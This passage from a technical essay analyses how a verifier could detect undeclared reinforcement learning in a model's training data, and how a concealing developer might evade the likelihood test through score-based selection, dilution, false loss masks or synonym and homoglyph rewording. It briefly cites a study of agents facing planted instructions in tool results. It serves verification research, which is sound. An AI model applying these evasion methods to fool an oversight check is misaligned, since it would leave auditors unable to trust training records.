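Researchers call this approach rejection sampling or expert iteration. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, write a step-by-step explanation and an answer for each question in a dataset. They kept the explanations that led to correct answers, fine-tuned on them, and used the resulting model to write the next set. On a test of common-sense questions, the final model was about as accurate as a fine-tuned model 30 times larger.

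They also showed that the loop approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Failed attempts then contribute nothing to the update, so it stays the same if they are deleted from the dataset.

*RAFT* (2023) applies the same idea to human preferences by training repeatedly on the best of several outputs. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) used a simplified version of the ReST method on Google's PaLM 2 models. On competition mathematics and programming, training on the models' own correct solutions worked better than training on human ones. They point out that their method holds the model that generates the samples fixed for a whole round, while standard reinforcement learning keeps updating it.

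One set of weights generates all the samples in a round, which should help a likelihood test. But the methods differ in where each round of training starts. ReST continues from the previous round's model, while STaR and Singh and colleagues' version restart from the original model each round to limit overfitting. In the first round of these two methods, the original model is both the generator and the preceding checkpoint. From the second round on, the previous round's model generates the samples, but the preceding checkpoint is still the original model.

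STaR creates two more problems for a verifier. It picks the most likely token at every step, so its samples score far below zero. When the model fails a question, the software also gives it the correct answer as a hint, asks for an explanation, and then deletes the hint from the training prompt. A verifier who scores that explanation with the committed prompt is therefore using the wrong context, because the model saw the hint when it wrote the explanation.

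*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) gives a recent example that would be easy to test. Qwen3-8B acted as a tool-using agent, and some tool results contained planted instructions that the user had not given. A program checked every action against a written policy. From 2,351 attempts at temperature 1, Yu selected 158 that completed the task without breaking the policy and fine-tuned the same model on them, so the generator is the checkpoint from just before fine-tuning.

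### What the failures add

Fine-tuning on those 158 successes reduced the share of attempts that broke the policy from 37.2 to 28.8 per cent. Yu then continued training with pairs of good and bad attempts, which lowered the share to 10.3 per cent. When the bad attempts in the pairs contained no violations and had failed for other reasons, the share was 31.9 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came from showing the model its violations, which a prover posing as a supervised trainer can't easily do.

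*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared the two kinds of training on counting problems, using Qwen3-4B-Base. The reinforcement-learning method, GRPO, samples a group of outputs for each prompt and rewards each one relative to the group's average. It beat fine-tuning on correct samples by 8 to 11 percentage points, even though Chaudhry tuned only the fine-tuning method. One round of fine-tuning barely changed the base model's accuracy. Three rounds, each with new samples from the latest model, closed about 30 per cent of the gap on one set of prompts.

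*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) offers a possible explanation, which is that penalising a wrong answer preserves variety by moving probability to other answers that were already fairly likely under the model. However, *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that RAFT, which trains only on good samples, was competitive with GRPO. The disagreement may come from how often each method draws new samples. RAFT resamples for every small batch, while Chaudhry's three-round version used only three generators, compared with 300 for GRPO.

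If so, a prover that trains only on successes has to resample often to match ordinary reinforcement learning. Frequent resampling keeps the generator close to the preceding checkpoint, where the likelihood test works best. A prover could avoid this by running ordinary reinforcement learning in private, failures included, and then training a clean copy of the original model on the best outputs. DeepSeek-R1's published recipe has the same structure, although DeepSeek was not hiding anything.

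### DeepSeek-R1's 600,000 reasoning samples

The Chinese company DeepSeek described the recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) and published it in *Nature* as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The recipe starts with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pre-trained model with 671 billion parameters. The last column of the table is inferred from the recipe, because nobody appears to have run the test on these samples.

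| Training stage | Starting weights | Source of the samples | Does the preceding checkpoint match the source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero | V3-Base | The model in training, at temperature 1 | Yes |
| "Cold-start" fine-tuning | V3-Base | R1-Zero, with heavy rewriting | No |
| First reinforcement-learning stage of R1 | The cold-start model | The model in training, at temperature 1 | Yes |
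| Fine-tuning on 800,000 samples | V3-Base | Mostly the checkpoint from the first stage | No |
| Second reinforcement-learning stage of R1 | The fine-tuned model | The model in training, at temperature 0.7 | Yes, after adjusting for temperature |

In the first two reinforcement-learning runs, the software generated 8,192 outputs at a time and split them into 16 batches, so the model had already been updated 15 times since generating the outputs when it trained on the last batch. Answering "yes" also requires assuming that DeepSeek saved checkpoints often enough to keep drift small.

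In the fourth stage, DeepSeek took the checkpoint from the first reinforcement-learning stage, sampled several responses to each prompt, and kept only the correct ones. It also removed reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a result of about 600,000 reasoning samples, plus about 200,000 samples for tasks such as writing and translation.

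The detailed counts roughly agree. The 626,933 reasoning samples consist of 395,285 for mathematics, 211,129 for code, 10,124 for science and 10,395 for logic, and 177,812 general samples bring the total to 804,745. The roughly 27,000 reasoning samples above 600,000 may be software-engineering data, which the text lists with the non-reasoning material but the counts probably include under code. The reasoning samples average about 6,500 tokens each, or about 4.1 billion in total, so a verifier would have plenty of text to score.

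DeepSeek then trained V3-Base on these samples for two to three passes. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an independent analysis, confirms that this stage "starts anew" from the base model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, also gives a total of about 800,000 samples, but it puts the cold-start set at more than 100,000, whereas *DeepSeek-R1* reports "thousands".

Starting again from the base model did little harm to performance. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the retrained base model solved 78.1 per cent of the problems, compared with 74.0 per cent for the checkpoint that generated the samples. The two models scored within about a point of each other on several other mathematics, science and coding tests. *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025) is less encouraging for a prover, because it found that fine-tuning on correct answers from a model trained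 by reinforcement learning worked less well than the reinforcement learning itself.

### Finding the right model to score with

A verifier using the basic procedure would score the 600,000 samples under V3-Base and would probably not find a match. Strictly, this result is correct, because a later model descended from V3-Base wrote the samples. DeepSeek also fine-tuned several Qwen and Llama models on the same 800,000 samples, which was plainly distillation for those models. A rule limiting reinforcement learning would have to specify whether it covers training on the output of a reinforcement-trained descendant, which the basic test does not detect.

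*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that the outputs of reinforcement-trained models had perplexities under the base model that closely matched the lower part of the range for the base model's own outputs. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that this perplexity keeps falling as reinforcement learning continues. Such text would therefore probably have a negative standardised score and resemble text sampled from V3-Base at a low temperature.

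R1's samples may score differently, because the generator had also learned a new style. During R1-Zero's training, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times more frequent, and "wait" had been almost absent at the start. V3-Base may assign these words low probability, which would raise the score. The cold-start data, with its conversational first-person style, could have the same effect. If these increases cancelled an effect that lowers the score, the result might be near zero even though the full distribution of token choices would still differ from V3-Base's.

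The verifier therefore also needs to score the samples under other models, starting with every checkpoint from the developer's related runs. For R1, these would include R1-Zero, the cold-start model and checkpoints from the first reinforcement-learning stage. Samples from a first-stage checkpoint should score near zero under the checkpoint that generated them, provided the verifier has the original prompts and allows for the sampling settings.

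The fine-tuning samples can come from many models. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek used supervised and reinforcement learning to train separate expert models for areas such as code and mathematics, then fine-tuned V3-Base on their best outputs. A verifier would have to match each category of samples with the expert that generated it. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a later example, a model for robots and other physical agents. Its developers drew four outputs per question from a version trained with reinforcement learning, filtered them, and trained again from the clean pre-trained checkpoint.

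A prover hiding its reinforcement learning would leave the generator off the list. The verifier would then have to trace the data to a supplier or find the hidden computation. Training R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours, compared with 5,000 for creating the fine-tuning data, so the reinforcement learning run would be much harder to hide than the sampling.

### How far the best of n differs from a random draw

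Suppose the verifier does have the generator. The remaining question is how much the filtering changes the score.

Let the developer draw $n$ outputs for a prompt and keep the one with the highest reward. Write $u$ for the probability that a new output would earn no more than the kept one. For a random output, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ to fall below a given $u$, all $n$ outputs must fall below it. This has probability $u^n$, so $u$ has the density $nu^{n-1}$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the kept outputs from random ones is then

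$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For $n = 16$, the number of outputs per question in R1's reinforcement learning, this is 1.84 nats per sample. That is less than 0.004 nats per token for a 500-token sample and about 0.0003 for an average R1 reasoning sample of 6,500 tokens.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper limit on the divergence, though earlier papers often treated it as exact. If a model has two possible outputs, each with a probability of one half, the divergence cannot exceed $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, however many draws the developer makes. The formula is nearly exact when the model is very unlikely to produce the same output twice, as with long reasoning. Mroueh (2024) proved the same limit under weaker assumptions in *Information Theoretic Guarantees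 For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*.

STaR and R1 keep every correct output instead of the single best one. If a share $c$ of the outputs is correct, each correct text becomes $1/c$ times as probable after filtering, so the divergence is exactly $\ln(1/c)$. In Chaudhry's mixed set of prompts, 7,961 of 19,200 outputs passed the filter, so the average divergence is at most about 0.9 nats per sample. For the hardest third of the prompts, only 595 of 6,528 passed, and the upper bound is about 2.4 nats. These figures ignore a small effect from removing duplicates.

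Average surprisal may change by much more than the divergence per token. Mroueh showed that selection with a divergence of $D$ can move the average of a quantity by up to $\sqrt{2D}$ standard deviations, provided the quantity's tails are no heavier than a normal curve's. For the best of 16, this limit is 1.9 standard deviations. In a 500-token sample from the three-token model, that equals 0.06 nats per token, about 16 times the divergence per token.

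Selection by reward comes close to this limit only if the reward is almost perfectly correlated with the score. If the two follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, choosing the best of 16 samples by reward shifts the average score by $1.77\rho$ standard deviations. For $\rho = 0.2$, the shift is 0.35 standard deviations, which is hard to notice in a single sample.

Whatever the grader prefers, at least 96 per cent of the samples kept by best-of-16 selection at temperature 1 score between −3 and 3. About 0.27 per cent of a model's outputs score outside that band, so a set of 16 contains at least one such output about 4 per cent of the time, and only then can the best of 16 fall outside. Keeping only correct answers can multiply the share outside by at most $1/c$, where $c$ is the fraction of answers that are correct. This is harmless if one answer in ten is correct, but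 if only one in 100 is, up to 27 per cent of the kept answers could fall outside.

Pooling 225 samples turns an average score of 0.35 into 5.3, which makes small shifts visible. A tolerance in nats per token again prevents a wrong verdict, because the shift in the 500-token example is only about 0.01 nats per token. Some filters may be more closely related to the score than correctness is. For example, removing exact duplicates discards copies of the model's most probable texts, and removing mixed-language reasoning may discard some of its least probable ones.

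### Selecting samples by their score

A prover could also use the score to select samples, keeping the correct rollouts that look least like the model's writing. If the scores follow a normal curve, the lowest of 16 is on average 1.8 standard deviations below the mean, close to Mroueh's limit. Only about 2 per cent of samples chosen this way score below −3.

To keep only samples that score below −3, the prover needs about 740 draws per kept sample. For scores below −5, it needs about 3.5 million. Accepting extreme scores in either direction halves these numbers. Whatever statistic the verifier uses, if the test misses a share $\varepsilon$ of honest rollouts, a prover that can only choose among complete rollouts needs $1/\varepsilon$ draws on average to find one the test misses.

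If producing R1's fine-tuning data took 5,000 GPU-hours and the prover then kept only one correct sample in 740, the total would be about 3.7 million GPU-hours. That is 25 times what DeepSeek reports for all of R1's training after V3-Base. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 an hour, this would cost $7.4 million, which a large company or a government could afford. The stricter threshold of −5 would cost about $35 billion.

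The selection would also show in the distribution of scores. Samples chosen to score below −3 would average about −3.3, with a standard deviation of only 0.27, while the model's unfiltered samples have a standard deviation of 1 and human writing probably has a larger one. A verifier who plotted the scores would see a narrow cluster just below −3. The prover could aim for a more natural spread, but would then need some samples with much more extreme scores, which take far more sampling to find.

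Selecting block by block requires generating much less text than selecting among whole rollouts. Suppose the prover divides a 500-token rollout into ten blocks, generates 16 versions of each block, and continues from the version with the lowest score. Each block's score falls by about 1.77 of its own standard deviations, and the whole sample's score falls by $1.77 \times \sqrt{10}$, or about 5.6, of its own. The prover generates only 16 times as much text, not counting rollouts that turn out to be wrong. Beirami and colleagues extended their limit to block-by-block selection, where the divergence can grow with every block.

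Even block-by-block selection is more work than the prover needs. In the three-token model, sampling at a temperature of 0.7 gives the same average surprisal with no extra computation. The proportions of the three tokens would also be nearly the same, so a verifier who fits a temperature would find a good match in both cases. Selecting high scores would similarly look like a temperature above 1. To defeat the temperature fit, a prover would have to select on a finer property of the text.

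### When the normal curve fails

These draw counts depend on the far tails of the score's distribution, where the normal approximation is least accurate. In a short sample, some scores are impossible. The lowest possible score for 20 tokens from the three-token model is −2.8, which occurs when every token is the most likely one, so no number of draws will produce −3.

Very predictable text makes the two tails unequal. In the earlier example, the model gives one token a probability of 0.997 and its alternative 0.003. The alternative is absent from 74 per cent of 100-token samples, and these get the lowest possible score, −0.5. Each appearance of the alternative raises the score by 1.8. Two or more appearances, which occur in 3.7 per cent of samples, bring the score above 3, and four or more bring it above 5. The prover would need only about 27 draws to get above 3 and about 4,000 to get above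 5, instead of 740 and 3.5 million.

This matters because chat models often have very low entropy on their own answers, as Llama-3.1-70B did. Long reasoning samples are safer, since they contain more uncertain tokens. To estimate how many samples the prover must draw to find one outside the band, the verifier can draw several thousand fresh rollouts from the checkpoint for the committed prompts and count how many fall outside it. If 4 per cent do, the prover needs about 25 draws.

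## A training set with one per cent self-generated samples: dilution and alteration

A prover could also hide its rollouts by mixing a few of them into a large amount of purchased text, without having to select them by score or disguise them. The test wrongly flags some purchased samples, so a few correct flags are hard to notice among the false alarms.

### Counting the flags

Suppose a verifier scores 10,000 committed samples with a test that flags 1 per cent of external samples and 90 per cent of self-generated ones. These rates are assumed for simple arithmetic, and nobody has measured them for this test. If every sample is external, the verifier should expect about 100 flags, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.99}$, or about 10.

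If 100 of the samples, or 1 per cent, are rollouts, the test flags about 90 of them and 99 of the other 9,900, for a total of about 189. That is 89 more than expected from a dataset with no rollouts, a difference of nearly nine standard deviations, so chance is not a plausible explanation. If only 10 samples are rollouts, the expected total is 109, and a dataset with no rollouts would produce at least that many flags about one time in five.

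In general, let $N$ be the number of samples, $r$ the share that are rollouts, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate. The rollouts add $Nr(d-f)$ flags on average. Measured in standard deviations of the honest count, the excess is

$$r\,(d-f)\sqrt{\frac{N}{f(1-f)}}.$$

The average excess, measured in standard deviations, grows with the square root of $N$, so a verifier can detect smaller shares by scoring more samples. For a share of 0.1 per cent, it reaches three standard deviations at about 112,000 samples. With that many samples, a verifier who acts only above three standard deviations would miss half of such cases. Catching 95 per cent of them takes about 280,000 samples. At 500 tokens each, those samples make up more than a quarter of a segment in Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run.

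The prover benefits from dilution only if it spreads its rollouts across the run. If rollouts made up 1 per cent of a run with 18 equal segments but all fell in one segment, they would make up 18 per cent of that segment. The verifier should therefore count flags separately for each segment and each declared supplier. It also has to allow for the number of counts it makes, because about one in 900 honest counts will exceed three standard deviations by chance.

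Dilution requires much more compute in fine-tuning, where the prover would have to train on 99 other samples for every rollout. It adds almost no compute in pre-training, because the developer wants to train on the other text anyway. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training used 14.8 trillion tokens, so R1's 4.1 billion tokens of reasoning samples would have made up less than 0.03 per cent of it.

### When the false-positive rate is uncertain

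The calculation above assumes that the verifier knows the false-positive rate exactly. In practice the rate depends on how much memorised, formulaic or machine-written text the purchased data contain. Suppose the verifier knows only that the rate is between 1 and 2 per cent.

| Rollouts among 10,000 samples | Expected flags if the false-positive rate is 1% | Expected flags if it is 2% |
|---|---|---|
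| 0 | 100 | 200 |
| 10 | 109 | 209 |
| 100 | 189 | 288 |
| 200 | 278 | 376 |
| 500 | 545 | 640 |

The 189 flags that looked conclusive are now unremarkable, because an honest dataset with a false-positive rate of 1.9 per cent would produce about as many. To avoid accusing honest provers, the verifier has to tolerate up to about 242 flags, which is 200 plus three standard deviations of 14. Adding 100 rollouts would usually push the count over this limit if the true false-positive rate is 2 per cent, but would leave it well below the limit if the rate is 1 per cent.

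With $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ as the limits of the false-positive rate, the smallest share of rollouts that the verifier can expect to notice in the worst case is

$$r_{\min} = \frac{(f_{\max}-f_{\min}) + 3\sqrt{f_{\max}(1-f_{\max})/N}}{d-f_{\min}}.$$

This gives 1.6 per cent for 10,000 samples. As $N$ grows, the square root shrinks towards zero but the difference $f_{\max}-f_{\min}$ stays the same, so the share never falls below 1.1 per cent. Chance errors largely cancel out across samples, but an error in the assumed rate shifts the expected count for every sample in the same direction, so it does not cancel. With a million samples, the verifier would see about 18,900 flags, which is within the honest range of 10,000 to 20,000.

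Scoring known external texts narrows the range. If the test flags 100 of 10,000 well-matched reference texts, the standard deviation of the difference between the two counts is 14, so an excess of 89 is again clear. But if the reference texts differ in kind from the purchased data, scoring more of them only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong rate.

A stricter threshold helps more. Suppose it lowers the detection rate to 50 per cent but also lowers the false-positive rate to between 0.01 and 0.02 per cent. A set of 10,000 samples with no rollouts then produces one or two flags, and 100 rollouts add 50. The false-positive rate is still uncertain by a factor of two, but the smallest share of rollouts that would be noticeable in a very large sample falls to 0.02 per cent. However, showing that the false-positive rate is that low would take tens of thousands of reference texts, and the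 likelihood test may not detect half of all rollouts at such a strict threshold.

The verifier can also trace flagged samples back to their suppliers. In the example with 189 flags, about 48 per cent are rollouts, compared with 1 per cent of the whole dataset. If the verifier traces ten of them, the chance that none is a rollout is about 0.2 per cent. Even with only 10 rollouts in the dataset, tracing 35 of the 109 flagged samples would find at least one rollout about 95 per cent of the time. This works at any false-positive rate, but it requires suppliers who keep records and tell the truth.

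### Which tokens the prover trained on

So far each sample has been either wholly self-generated or wholly external. The transcripts used to train agents (models that act through tools) contain both. The model writes reasoning and a command, a program runs the command, and the program's output goes into the transcript before the model writes again. *Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) used 50,000 transcripts of work at a computer terminal, totalling 0.71 billion tokens, about 45 per cent of which came from the terminal.

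Training software handles this with a loss mask, a list that marks each token 1 if it counts towards the update and 0 if it doesn't. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning in practice, gives the usual rule, which assigns 1 to the model's reasoning, tool calls and final answer, and 0 to tool results and retrieved passages.

A verifier who ignores the mask will misjudge genuine rollouts. For example, a 1,000-token transcript from the three-token model might include 450 tokens from an environment that chooses uniformly. Those tokens alone would raise the standardised score by 12.6, so the verifier would attribute the whole transcript to an outside source.

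Environment text can also look self-generated. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, trained agents to predict the terminal's output as well as to act. On tasks similar to its training tasks, their 14-billion-parameter agent's average surprisal for terminal output in another model's transcripts fell from 0.24 to 0.07 nats. The lower figure is equivalent to a perplexity of 1.07, below the 1.16 that Llama 3 8B gave its own Python answers. A verifier searching for low surprisal would probably attribute this output to the agent, although no language model wrote it.

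The weight on each token matters too. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues write the loss for supervised training as

$$\mathcal{L}_\lambda = -\frac{\sum_{i\in\mathcal{A}}\ln p(y_i\mid y_{<i}) + \lambda\sum_{i\in\mathcal{O}}\ln p(y_i\mid y_{<i})}{|\mathcal{A}|+\lambda|\mathcal{O}|},$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of tokens in the agent's turns, $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of environment tokens and $\lambda$ is the weight on the environment's tokens. In their corpus, $\lambda = 1$ gives environment tokens 45 per cent of the total weight, while $\lambda = 0.05$ would give them about 4 per cent. The weights can even vary from token to token. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) leaves out environment tokens that the model already predicts confidently, so the mask depends on the weights at that moment.

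If 99 per cent of a dataset has zero weight in training, the model learns only from the remaining 1 per cent. The verifier should therefore sample data in proportion to its training weight, so that zero-weight padding does not lower the apparent share of rollouts.

This requires the prover to commit to each token's loss weight along with the text. The training software often has these weights already. *Selective Rollout* (2026), for example, builds the mask while generating each rollout and stores it beside the tokens. A false mask should show up when the verifier re-runs the segment, because a different mask produces a different update. A hash of the text alone would not reveal it. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-4B on identical transcripts, one with the terminal's output masked and one without, and then gave both the same reinforcement learning. On a benchmark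 of terminal tasks, the masked copy solved 5.6 per cent at the first attempt and the unmasked copy solved 7.2 per cent.

A mask does not show who wrote the tokens. In *SSRL* (2025), the model writes its own imitation search results, and masking them still improved performance. In the terminal corpus, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the agent's turns, so the Qwen models trained on unmasked tokens they had not written. The verifier should base its main score on the tokens that affected the update, with everything before them as context. It can then score the masked passages separately. If supposed search results closely match the preceding checkpoint's probabilities, the rest of the transcript probably came from that checkpoint too.

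### How much alteration changes the score

A prover could also edit its rollouts before committing them. Rewording generally moves text away from the model's distribution, because the new words are not sampled from the model. Benchmarks of machine-text detectors give a rough idea of how large this effect is.

*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) applied 11 kinds of alteration to text from 11 models and set each detector's threshold to flag 5 per cent of unaltered human text. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) tested nine detectors on part of the same collection, with a limit of 1 per cent on human text flagged. The table gives the percentage of machine texts caught. GLTR is an older detector based on token probabilities. Homoglyphs are characters that look alike, such as the Latin and Cyrillic letter "a".

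| Alteration | Binoculars, Dugan and colleagues | GLTR, Dugan and colleagues | Binoculars, Shill and Nandi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6 | 62.6 | 74 |
| Misspellings | 78.0 | 59.8 | – |
| Paraphrase by another model | 80.3 | 47.2 | 68 |
| Synonyms | 43.5 | 31.2 | 30 |
| Homoglyphs | 37.7 | 24.3 | – |

In Shill and Nandi's tests, replacing only about a fifth of the words with synonyms weakened Binoculars far more than paraphrasing did. Machine text consists largely of high-probability words, and a substitute is usually less probable. In the three-token model, replacing tokens at the same rate, 21 per cent, with uniformly random choices raises the average score of a 500-token rollout from zero to about 4.1. A test that flags scores between −3 and 3 would miss most of these rollouts.

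Paraphrasing has only a mild effect on Binoculars, but this doesn't show that a verifier's test for the checkpoint's own samples would be equally robust. Binoculars detects machine text in general, and a paraphrase by another model is still machine text. Shill and Nandi suggest that the paraphraser adds its own signature without removing the generator's. Some traces of the checkpoint may therefore survive, but the standardised score could move well away from zero because another model chose many of the words.

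Detectors can learn to recognise known alterations, but only to a limited extent. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025), a report on a competition based on RAID, found that homoglyphs, paraphrases and synonyms were the hardest to defend against, even though entrants had the code that produced them.

Alterations to characters are easier to undo than synonym substitutions, because nothing in the altered text shows which word a synonym replaced. Shill and Nandi removed invisible characters, replaced look-alike letters and collapsed repeated spaces. For text with invisible characters, this restored 97 per cent of documents exactly and returned every detector to its original performance.

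A verifier can still use the words that remain. It could treat each token as coming from the checkpoint with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and from a broad set of substitutes with probability $\varepsilon$:

$$q_t(y) = (1-\varepsilon)\,p_t(y) + \varepsilon\,r_t(y).$$

The verifier would then estimate $\varepsilon$ from the text, just as it estimates a temperature. A lightly reworded rollout should fit with a small $\varepsilon$, while most external text should need a larger one. Nobody appears to have tried this on training data. One complication is that the checkpoint generated each unaltered word from the original preceding text, but the verifier can only score that word given the edited text. As with unknown sampling settings, the verifier would also have to check how well reference texts fit.

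Honest developers alter text too, when they correct spelling, convert file formats or remove web code. Most robustness tests alter only the machine text and compare it with unaltered human writing, but Shill and Nandi altered both. With thresholds set to flag 1 per cent of unaltered human text, a plain likelihood detector flagged 98 per cent of human texts containing invisible characters in one collection and all 1,440 such texts in a second. Binoculars, another detector, flagged 62 per cent in the first collection and 31 per cent in the second.

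On 50-word texts, a trained classifier called RADAR flagged 61 per cent of human texts at a threshold set for 1 per cent false alarms. Fast-DetectGPT kept its false alarms at 1 per cent, but its detection rate fell from 72 to 32 per cent. These error rates would not carry over to the likelihood test, but they make the earlier range of 1 to 2 per cent look optimistic. The verifier should clean its reference texts in the same way as the purchased data and cut them to similar lengths.

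### What alteration costs the prover

Editing prose takes little effort. A small model can suggest synonyms, and having a second model rewrite every sample would probably take about as much compute as generating the samples again. But the edited answers also have to stay correct. In Shill and Nandi's tests, texts with synonyms scored 0.92 for similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical, and paraphrases scored 0.87. That may be good enough for a film review, but a single wrong word can ruin a proof or a program, so the prover would have to grade the samples again and discard the failures. RAID contains no code, so its figures don't show how much the prover could reword a program without breaking it.

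The effect on training is less clear, because no published experiment seems to have measured what a model loses by learning from altered versions of its own rollouts. The closest evidence concerns tool output, which also appears in rollouts but isn't written by the model. *VerlTool* (2025) warns that such tokens can destabilise training. *Search-R1* (2025) found that masking retrieved text made training more stable and improved results. In *ZeroSearch* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 36.07 on seven question-answering tests with retrieved documents masked and 34.53 without the mask. In *Tool-Star* (2025), removing the mask made the reward collapse to −1, although earlier work with a single tool had not shown this problem.

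Training on external tokens can help when their weight is small. Shrivastava and colleagues raised Qwen3-8B's success rate on a terminal benchmark from 2.70 to 5.17 per cent with a weight of 0.05 on the terminal's output. At a weight of 0.2, training could collapse into rollouts with predictable but useless output.

These experiments used reinforcement learning, while a prover posing as a supervised trainer would use the ordinary loss, which works routinely on external text. I therefore expect alteration to reduce the data's value without destroying it. The prover would lose some of the benefit of training on the model's own wording, including the reduced forgetting that Wu and colleagues reported. The model would also learn some of the rewriter's habits.

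### Other evidence a verifier could add

When the score is inconclusive, the verifier can look for effects of reinforcement learning on the model itself. In *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning to identify which prompts the developer had used. For each prompt, they sampled several answers from each checkpoint and measured how much the success rate and the token probabilities had changed. They combined these measurements using a small classifier trained on prompts that they knew had or had not been used.

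On mathematics problems with four trained models, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.84. Methods based on likelihood or entropy never exceeded 0.65. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) suggests this is because the reward does not depend on the wording of a reference answer, so training need not change that answer's likelihood.

Liu and colleagues' method worked best on prompts where the model was still learning, with an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.94. It performed close to chance on prompts the model could already solve every time. In GRPO, answers have zero advantage when every answer in their group earns the same reward, so these prompts have little effect on the weights. The models had also trained on their prompts up to 60 times, and the method did little better than chance early in training.

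Dilution weakens this evidence as well. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the method found 7 to 15 per cent of the prompts used for reinforcement learning. If a developer had used none of 10,000 prompts, the method would still flag about 10, with a standard deviation of 3. Using 1 per cent of them would raise the count by only 7 to 15.

Records of computation provide evidence that doesn't depend on the text. In Shrivastava and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3-8B, often fewer than 15 per cent of rollouts succeeded, so a prover keeping only successes would have to generate about seven for each one it kept. Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on it, so generation would take a little over twice as much computation as training on the kept samples. In INTELLECT-2, generation took 4.5 times as much computation as training. If rollouts make up 1 per cent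 of the training set, generating them would therefore add roughly 2 to 5 per cent to the training computation. If they make up 0.1 per cent, it would add less than half a per cent. A verifier might notice the larger amount on an isolated cluster, but not at a company that also serves a chatbot from the same chips.

A third sign is that a model's answers to a prompt used in its reinforcement learning tend to be similar to one another. Zhang and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each prompt and found each answer's edit distance to its nearest neighbour (the share of characters or tokens that would have to change to turn one into the other). Their score is the average of the ten smallest distances. Across eight models, its AUROC averaged 0.70, compared with 0.60 for perplexity, and ranged from 0.57 to 0.80. During one training run, they also grouped the answers by their reasoning. The answers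 fell into at most two groups for 45 per cent of the training prompts, compared with 22 per cent of new prompts.

In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues ask the model for an answer and then for a different one. They take similar entropy patterns in the two answers as a sign that the model has settled on one line of reasoning. The method's average AUROC was 0.70 for a Qwen model and 0.64 for a DeepSeek model, while perplexity performed close to chance.

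The method did less well in other researchers' tests. Zhang and colleagues measured an average of 0.51 across their eight models. *LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 0.70, 0.44 and 0.42 on three models. On the same models, its own detector, which uses the model's internal activations, scored 0.63, 0.80 and 0.54. The *LaRA* tests used only 60 problems per model, and the problems used in training came from different sources than the new ones, so some of the differences may reflect the problems themselves.

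Narrow answers are also not specific to reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues' score reached 0.76 on prompts used to distil a model from the outputs of one trained with reinforcement learning. Narrow answers to the committed prompts would therefore be consistent with a prover's claim that it bought such outputs.

Narrow answers would be more informative on prompts missing from the committed data. A verifier could test the model on public problem sets that developers often use for reinforcement learning. Narrow answers there would suggest undeclared training, either of this model or of another model whose outputs it learned from. Rewording the prompts would do little to hide this training, since paraphrasing them lowered the AUROC only from 0.72 to 0.71.

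A test with an AUROC of 0.70 gives weak evidence about one prompt, but the verifier can pool results from many. If the scores of used and unused prompts are normally distributed with equal variance, this AUROC means that their averages differ by 0.74 standard deviations. If the developer had used all of 100 suspected prompts, their average score would differ from that of 100 new prompts of similar difficulty by about five standard errors. If the developer had used only a tenth of the suspected prompts, the verifier would need about 3,300 prompts in each set, or more than 200,000 sampled answers, to get a difference of three standard errors.
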